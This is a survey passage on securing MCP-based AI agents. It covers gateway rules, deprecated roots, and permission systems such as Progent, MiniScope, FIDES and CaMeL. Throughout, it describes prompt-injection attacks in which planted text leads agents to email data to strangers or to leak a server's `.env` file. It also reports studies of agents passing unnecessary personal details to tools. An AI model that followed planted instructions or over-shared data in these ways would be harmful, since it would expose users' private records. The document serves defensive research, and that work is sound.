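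Research on defences has also neglected this part of the system. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences by the component that has to apply them. It finds that most protect tools, and that gaps persist in the protection of hosts, network connections and the supply of servers.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends lists of approved servers. It also suggests host settings that ordinary users can't change, to keep confirmation prompts switched on. An organisation could use locked settings to keep servers separate too, with one profile for each type of session. The bookshop's back-office profile would contain only the database and file servers, so an employee couldn't add a web server. The profile would also have to switch off the host's own web search, which sends queries out even though it isn't an MCP server.

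### Gateways that miss resource reads

A gateway can apply rules to requests from many hosts. An ordinary web gateway usually decides by address and user, so it can't distinguish MCP tool calls, prompt requests and resource reads, which clients send to the same address. Jausovec (2026), in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway*, shows how a gateway that parses MCP messages can. The gateway filters the lists of tools, prompts and resources that a client receives, then checks again each time the client tries to use one.

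These rules, for an invented bookshop server, permit one tool and one resource:

```yaml
mcpAuthorization:
  rules:
    - allow: 'mcp.tool.name == "count_orders"'
    - allow: 'mcp.resource.name == "shop://postage-rates"'
```

Despite its name, `mcp.resource.name` refers to the resource's address. Suppose the server also has a tool that exports customer details and a resource that contains the same details. The result depends on whether the administrator lists what to allow or what to block:

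| Rules | Call `count_orders` | Call `export_customers` | Read `shop://customers` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Block `export_customers` | allowed | refused | allowed |
| The two rules above | allowed | refused | refused |

An administrator who blocks only the export tool leaves the same data readable as a resource. Any tool or resource the server's developer adds later will also be open.

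Some gateway rules can't cover resources. The access-control software Pomerium has a rule that matches tools by name, but it applies only to `tools/call` requests, according to iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Securing MCP Servers and MCP Apps with Pomerium*. Blocking a tool this way has no effect on `resources/read` requests. A separate Pomerium rule can control who connects, but only to the server as a whole.

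Traefik's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* includes a rule that permits reads only at addresses beginning with `file://safe/`, and WSO2's *MCP Authorization* describes separate controls for tools, resources and prompts. Checking only the start of an address can fail if the rest leads out of the permitted folder, as in the Langflow flaw, so the server also has to check the resolved path.

A read-only profile can still expose sensitive data. The "observe" profile in Stacklok's *Cedar policies* allows listing and reading but blocks every tool call. This stops an agent from changing anything through a tool, but it lets sensitive resources into the context. To keep them out, the administrator would need to name the resources the agent may read.

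A gateway may control file access better when a server offers files as resources rather than through a tool. According to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, a tool's arguments aren't available when the gateway applies its authorization rules. An administrator can therefore use these rules to allow or refuse a `read_file` tool, but not to limit it to one folder. If the server offers the same files as resources, a rule can name each file's address. Jausovec describes an add-on service that inspects arguments and can remove secrets from results. He recommends refusing requests whenever that service is unavailable.

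The July 2026 revision requires `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers on HTTP requests, so simpler gateways can use the method header to tell a resource read from a tool call without parsing the message. This is safe only if some component checks that the header matches the message, since a client could otherwise put a harmless method in the header and a different one in the message.

Protocol changes can leave old rules incomplete. Model Context Protocol replaced `resources/subscribe` with `subscriptions/listen`. WSO2's policy evaluates only methods under `tools/`, `resources/` and `prompts/`, so it wouldn't cover the new method. The exposure is small because these subscriptions deliver change notifications, which don't include a resource's contents.

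Kale (2026) points out in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that gateways now have to inspect every call, not just the start of a session, because MCP no longer has its own sessions. A gateway may also be unable to tell which conversation each request came from, which makes it harder to keep servers separate. If the bookshop's owner uses the same token in the back-office and public sessions, the gateway applies the same rules to both and has to allow everything that either needs. Each type of session therefore needs its own token or its own gateway address.

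In May, the NSA called MCP-aware proxies limited and still maturing, and advised caution with sensitive data. More recent products have useful rules for resources, but the differences between them support the NSA's caution. Jausovec recommends that, after any change, administrators check the list of tools, call an allowed tool and try to call a hidden one directly. They should also try to read a forbidden resource.

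### Why roots were never a boundary

Roots, which clients used to point servers to the relevant folders, looked like a built-in limit on file access.

Some official Model Context Protocol documentation made roots sound like a security control. The Ruby library's page, *Roots*, says they "define the boundaries of where a server can operate", and the TypeScript library's page, *Provide roots*, calls a root a boundary for file operations. The Coalition for Secure AI lists support for roots under sandboxing and isolation, as a control against path traversal.

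In the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", and the protocol doesn't make servers stay inside them. If the bookshop's host lists only the manuals folder as a root, the file server still has the same operating-system permissions as before. A well-written server will stay in the folder, but a faulty or malicious one can open the payroll.

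According to the official changelog, roots still work despite their deprecation in the 2026-07-28 revision, but new software should not adopt them. The maintainers can remove them no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated Features*, 2026).

Van Gent (2026) argues in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that roots should be deprecated because few clients and servers used them, servers didn't have to respect them, and developers had clearer ways to pass the same information. He also argues that removing them slightly improves security, because a list of roots gives a server information about the user's file system.

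Of the suggested replacements, only server configuration is normally outside the model's control, because the model writes tool parameters and may also choose resource addresses. Planted text could therefore change a folder name in a tool call, but not one that an administrator set when starting the server, unless the agent can edit the configuration file. The server might still fail to enforce the administrator's setting, so the operating system also needs to restrict the server's permissions.

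### Whether MCP needs to exchange roles

The NSA also says that MCP can't exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, which makes it difficult to enforce or verify the boundaries between tasks or services. In role-based access control, an organisation attaches permissions to roles such as "accountant" or "support worker", and people get them through their role.

The July revision, two months later, didn't fill this gap. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, reviews its six authorization changes. They help clients find the right authorization server and check who issued a response, and they clarify how clients keep earlier scopes when requesting new ones. Tabata finds no fundamentally new authorization concepts among them, and none lets a client and server exchange role information. The revision also removed the opening handshake, which would have been the obvious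 place for that exchange.

The complaint is still accurate, but it matters more for verification than for enforcement. An organisation's login system can already put a person's role in the access token, and a server or gateway can check that role on every request. Rules in agentgateway can make this check, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends role-based or similar checks in the services themselves.

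Verification is harder because a host has no standard way to query a server for the stores a given token can read. The host therefore can't compute R and warn the bookshop's owner that connecting the web server would create two new routes, so the administrator has to do step 3 by hand. Scopes help only partly, since each server's developer decides whether a name like `files:read` covers one folder or the whole disk. A standard way to declare roles or stores would save work, although a faulty or malicious server could still leave some out.

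The NSA is less convincing when it attributes the leak from private GitHub repositories to a lack of fine-grained authorization. GitHub already offered tokens limited to individual repositories when the researchers ran their attack.

### How often access is too broad

Excess access is well documented, though much of the evidence comes from outside MCP. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, which found that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows over-privileged. They also cite a test of 11 AI agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. That is a good reason to remove the more powerful tool when a weaker one will do.

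Asking the user each time may not correct this. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a figure showing that users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This suggests that prompts stop few actions, though it doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

Agents also share more than necessary when no attack is involved. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes a test of three commercial models on 20 realistic tasks. In 10 tasks, all three passed unnecessary personal details to a tool, and in 15, at least two did. One weather query included a clinic's full street address and mentioned a cardiology appointment, although the weather service needed only the city. Twenty tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that separating sensitive stores from outbound tools could reduce accidental disclosure as well as theft.

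None of these studies measures how much separation reduces leaks in real use. The route count shows which routes an arrangement removes, but not how often anyone would have used them.

### What separation costs

The bookshop would have to maintain five credentials, three host profiles and any gateway rules, and review them whenever a server changes. A larger organisation might have hundreds of servers and several levels of classification. The right limits are also hard to set in advance. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) points out that a phone app usually has a well-defined purpose, whereas MCP software is a general link between agents and other systems.

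Separation also removes some of the most useful combinations. The back-office agent can't look up a book on a publisher's website while checking an order. The mail agent can't read the database, so it can't find customers whose orders are late and write to them. If this makes the agent too inconvenient, employees may go back to one session with everything connected, or use a personal account that the shop doesn't control.

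For an occasional task, the owner can move the data by hand. Suppose 20 customers need an email about a delay. The owner asks the back-office agent for their names, addresses and order numbers, checks the list and pastes it into the mail session. The pasted text bypasses the limit on readable stores, and planted text in the mailbox could cause those details to leak. But the mail session contains only 20 customers' details, whereas connecting the database would have let the session read all 50,000 orders.

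## When one task needs both private data and an outside channel

Copying a few details between sessions by hand works for an occasional mailing, but not for a job that comes up many times a day. Suppose a customer, Ana, emails the bookshop to ask when order 5012 will arrive, and the owner tells the agent to answer her. The agent has to read text from outside, look up a private record and send an email. Any session that can do this meets all three of Willison's conditions, however the owner divides up the servers.

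Planted text could make the agent send Ana's order to a stranger or include another customer's order in its reply to Ana. An outgoing filter has to let the shop's mail through, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an attacker can then get sensitive data out in a plausible email. The shop needs limits on individual calls, or a way to track who may see each piece of data.

### Rules written for one request

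Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. It holds a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. It blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error message, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task. For Ana's email, the rules might end up like this (in simplified notation):

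```
allow read_order   when order_no == 5012
allow search_mail  when text == "5012"
allow send_email   when to == "ana@example.com"
```

With these rules, the agent can't write to a stranger or open Ben's order.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It starts from the owner's request and the list of tools, before any email or order has reached it, so planted text can't influence the first version. But the owner didn't mention Ana's address, so the rules have to change as the agent learns more:

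1. From the request, the model allows the agent to read order 5012, search for related mail and send email to anyone.
2. The agent reads the order, which includes Ana's address. The model narrows the email rule to that address.
3. The agent reads an email containing planted text. If the text fools the model, it proposes a second recipient.

Progent accepts the second change automatically but not the third. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

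A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that it allows nothing new. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions like this by proof, makes the comparison. Adding a recipient fails the test, so Progent asks an approver, which can be a person or a preset rule. Replacing Ana's address with a different one would also need approval.

The solver checks only whether a policy has grown, so a first version that is too broad, such as one that lets the agent read every order, triggers no approval request. The order of the steps matters too. If the agent reads the planted email while it may still write to anyone, the fooled model could "narrow" the rule to the attacker's address, and the solver would accept the change. A safer first version would leave out `send_email` until the agent knows the address, but the owner would then have to approve an expansion for every reply.

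*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the related objection that planted text in a tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen its limits. In the May 2026 version of Progent, the solver turns any such loosening into an approval request, so the approver decides whether the limits change.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

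In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when only the first version of the rules was used, and none succeeded with careful human review. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised the success rate only slightly.

In the AgentDojo test, the researchers used a general policy that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, and calls allowed by that policy were never checked against the task's own rules. The 1.0% result therefore shows that Progent stopped most harmful actions, but not that the agent read only what it needed.

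### Permissions taken from the service

In *MiniScope* (2025), Zhu, Tseng and colleagues avoid relying on a model to write the policy. They use the scopes that services such as Gmail already define. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of functions it unlocks. Suppose a mail service has one scope for reading (10 functions), one for sending (2) and one for full access (50). Answering Ana requires both reading and sending. The two narrow scopes unlock 12 functions in total and full access unlocks 50, so the solver picks the narrow ones.

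The user can then refuse the new scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes and keeps the account's real credentials away from the agent.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting requires a broader scope, so the user sees an unexpected request for full access and can refuse.

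MiniScope would protect the bookshop less, because writing to a stranger requires the same scope as writing to Ana. Zhu and colleagues state that they don't defend against attacks that stay within a granted scope. They chose broad permissions to avoid prompting users about every recipient. MiniScope could be extended to limit recipients.

Counting functions is also a poor measure of how private the data is. A scope that unlocks a single function for reading the payroll would count as only 1. MiniScope treats Google Calendar's scopes for reading public events and for reading the user's own events as equivalent, because both unlock the same functions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the set of scopes with the lowest count is unique. If two sets tie, the count gives no reason to prefer the one that exposes less.

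Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permissions were, how long the checks took and how often users had to confirm, but not how often attacks succeeded. On generated requests for ten real applications, proprietary models that chose scopes themselves found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and open models did so 20–34% of the time. MiniScope's solver and checks added 1–6% to the running time.

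The researchers also found that six ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although the interface advertised only reading.

### Labels that stay with the data

Suppose Ana's parcel is late because it is travelling with Ben's. The agent has a good reason to read both orders. Progent's rules could allow both reads and the email to Ana, and the agent might then include Ben's address in that email. Permissions on separate calls don't prevent this unless a rule also checks the email's text.

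Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system with two kinds of label. A secrecy label lists the people who may read the data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result keeps only the readers that both allow:

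{shop, Ana} ∩ {shop, Ben} = {shop}

A strict secrecy rule blocks an email to Ana that draws on both orders, because she isn't in the combined set. The combined data is also untrusted if either order is.

For a simple reply about order 5012, the labels would look like this:

| Step | Who may read the data | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The owner asks for a reply | anyone | trusted |
| 2. The agent reads the address, status and date from the order | shop, Ana | trusted |
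| 3. The agent fetches Ana's email | shop, Ana | untrusted |
| 4. An isolated model classifies her question | shop, Ana | untrusted, but one of three answers |
| 5. The agent drafts a reply from the order | shop, Ana | trusted, with an exception for step 4 |
| 6. The agent sends the reply to Ana | FIDES checks the labels | FIDES checks the labels |

At step 3, FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. At step 4, a second model with no tools reads the email and must answer "delivery date", "change of address" or "refund". The main model can then read the answer. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy can make an exception for it because a choice among three options carries less than two bits of information, too little to contain instructions. Costa and colleagues describe such fixed answer formats but did not test them.

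Before an email goes out, FIDES checks whether every recipient may read the data in it and whether the decision to send came from trusted data. In the tested version, `send_email` needs to pass only one of these checks. If the model mistakenly included Ben's order, with no untrusted text in its context, the email would still go out, because FIDES treats a trusted decision to disclose something as intentional.

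CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, has a model write the whole plan as a program before any outside data arrives. The plan for Ana could look like this, with the labels as comments:

```python
order = read_order(5012)      # from the shop; for shop and Ana
mail = search_mail("5012")    # from outside; for shop and Ana

# From outside; for shop and Ana
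question = isolated_model("What does she ask?", mail)

# From both sources; for shop and Ana
reply = isolated_model("Answer this", question,
                       order.status, order.due_on)

# Allowed: the address is from the shop, and Ana may read the reply
send_email(to=order.email, body=reply)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, it labels inputs by source and checks policies when each tool runs. Planted text in the email could change `question` and `reply`, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a line to the plan to read Ben's order.

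Fixing the plan early makes the agent less flexible. If Ana also asks to cancel her order, the agent can do so only if the plan already has a branch for it. FIDES can adapt more easily because it chooses one call at a time. Shi and colleagues also write that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and reduces its usefulness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a purpose-built language, because features such as exceptions make it hard to prove where information can flow.

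Neither system guarantees that the reply is true. In the CaMeL plan, text planted in the email could make the isolated model promise Ana a refund, and the labels would still permit the message because Ana is allowed to read it.

Labels can also miss information that the agent reveals through its choices. If it emails Ana only when Ben's order is late, she learns something about Ben from an email that contains none of his data. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would essentially require banning public actions after any private read, which would rule out most useful work.

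Somebody also has to supply the labels. For email, Costa and colleagues inferred the permitted readers from the sender and recipients, although people may have shared a message more widely. The bookshop would need a rule that only the shop and the customer who placed an order can read it. FIDES would enforce that rule just as strictly if it were wrong.

### How many tasks the agent can still finish

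Costa and colleagues also used AgentDojo. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 planted attacks succeeded. Hiding untrusted text without FIDES's checks reduced that number to 21, and turning the checks on reduced it to zero.

Labelling was easier in the benchmark than it would be in practice, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. An administrator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

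Security also reduced task completion. This table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack under way. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Model and defence | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |
| o1, none | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84% |
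| o1, FIDES | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 61% |

Costa and colleagues highlight that FIDES completes 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, than a basic agent that has to pass the same kind of checks. Compared with an unprotected agent, FIDES's completion rate is 34 percentage points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1. They call the loss modest, which seems to understate it.

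The loss is much smaller for office work, the setting closest to answering Ana, at 5.5 points with o1. Only 5% of the office tasks required the agent to choose its actions after reading the data, compared with about 43% in Slack and 44% in banking. FIDES suits a request like "Tell Ana when her order will arrive" well, but not one like "Do whatever Ana's email asks", where untrusted text has to determine the agent's actions.

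### Resources that bypass the checks

None of these evaluations covers MCP resources. AgentDojo and ASB deliver their data through tool results. Shi and colleagues moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP servers and connected them to real agent software, where Progent kept attack success at around 1%, but they moved only tools. Zhu and colleagues' test agent also calls MCP functions, and *ToolMinimize*, which removes unnecessary personal details from tool calls, has an MCP adapter that intercepts `tools/call` requests.

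This gap matters because a host can put a resource into the context without a tool call. If the owner attaches Ana's order from a menu, Progent has no tool call to check. FIDES, as tested, labels data through wrappers around tools, so it would not label the attachment.

The problem is worse if the host pastes the resource into the user's message, as fast-agent did in Zhao and colleagues' tests. FIDES labels user messages as trusted and public by default. Progent's rule-writing model also treats the user's request as safe, so text planted in the resource could affect even the first version of the rules.

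A host developer could fix this by labelling every resource when it arrives, before building the message. MCP's annotations wouldn't supply the labels, because they don't record who may read a resource.

Coverage can be incomplete for tools too. An administrator can run Progent as a proxy in front of the MCP servers without changing the agent, but calls to the agent's built-in tools then bypass the proxy.

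### Successors in 2026

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets an upper limit on a task's permissions before any repository text or tool output is available. When the agent delegates work to another agent, that agent's permissions must fall within the same limit. For the bookshop, a limit set this early would have to allow for a recipient whose address the agent doesn't know yet.

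The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (September 2026) covers two other designs. AgenTRIM narrows the available tools at each step, and PAuth derives permissions from the parts of a request written in ordinary language. The review warns that those parts can be ambiguous. It finds no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

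Common agent software has been slower to adopt these ideas. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks and found that they controlled what an agent could use but by default didn't authorise each call.

The published results for these defences are also for older models. Even the May 2026 version of Progent tests agents built on models from mid-2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the FIDES results are for GPT-4o and o1. *ToolMinimize* uses simulated profiles of older models, and these profiles alter prepared tool calls in fixed ways.

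The checks in Progent and FIDES don't depend on the agent's model, so an agent with a newer model should face the same limits. It might complete more tasks within them, as o1 completed more than GPT-4o, but these papers can't show how many more.

### Whether stronger models need fewer limits

The shop may be giving up a lot of completed work for little benefit if newer models ignore planted instructions, and there is some evidence that they do. Without a defence, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o but only 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4. Two newer models also never leaked the file in Zhao, Hou and colleagues' tests. An owner might reasonably choose an agent that finishes 84% of its tasks and rarely falls for an attack over one that finishes 61%.

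Progent's results weaken the case for choosing one or the other. It reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%, with little or no loss of completed tasks. Newer models also differ in their resistance to attacks, as Birhan and colleagues found when they tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a test by the security company OX Security that shows what can happen when the model is the only remaining safeguard. OX ran Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller Claude model. A malicious MCP server first requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, and got them without the user being prompted again.

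According to OX's summary, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour after a user chooses "always allow", and that a model's detection of malicious content is "a best-effort heuristic, not a security boundary". Anthropic, which trains the model, is therefore advising users not to treat the model's judgement as an access control.

Muncaster gives a result only for Haiku 3.5. If a newer model refused to read `.env` in the same test, that would be encouraging, but it would show only that this model, in this host, refused this request once. A model that reads the file half the time would still pass a single test half the time. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 consecutive independent passes. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of request tested.

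The permission would also be the same after the newer model refused. The server could still get `.env` if the model complied, and the owner would have no sign of this, because the file stays unread whether the model refuses or an access limit blocks the request. If the host later switched to a cheaper model, the protection could disappear without any change to the settings.

A standing approval also hides the difference between the request the user saw and later ones. In OX's test, the user approved a harmless file, but the approval covered other files too. A log that records only whether each read had permission would show nothing wrong.

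Approvals can also outlast the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call and keeping permissions minimal over time. Suppose the owner chooses "always allow" for reading orders and sending email while answering Ana. Each call that day may be justified, but the agent still has both permissions when it summarises a stranger's web page a week later.

MiniScope also offers "always allow". In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, a user who always chose it had to confirm only the first few requests, while a user who chose "allow once" every time faced the most prompts. Approving access for a single session is a compromise between the two, because MiniScope discards those permissions when the session ends.

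The owner can save almost as many clicks with an approval that includes the arguments. "Always allow emails to the address on the order I've asked about" would cover Ana's reply and the next customer's. The owner would still have to approve an email to any other address.
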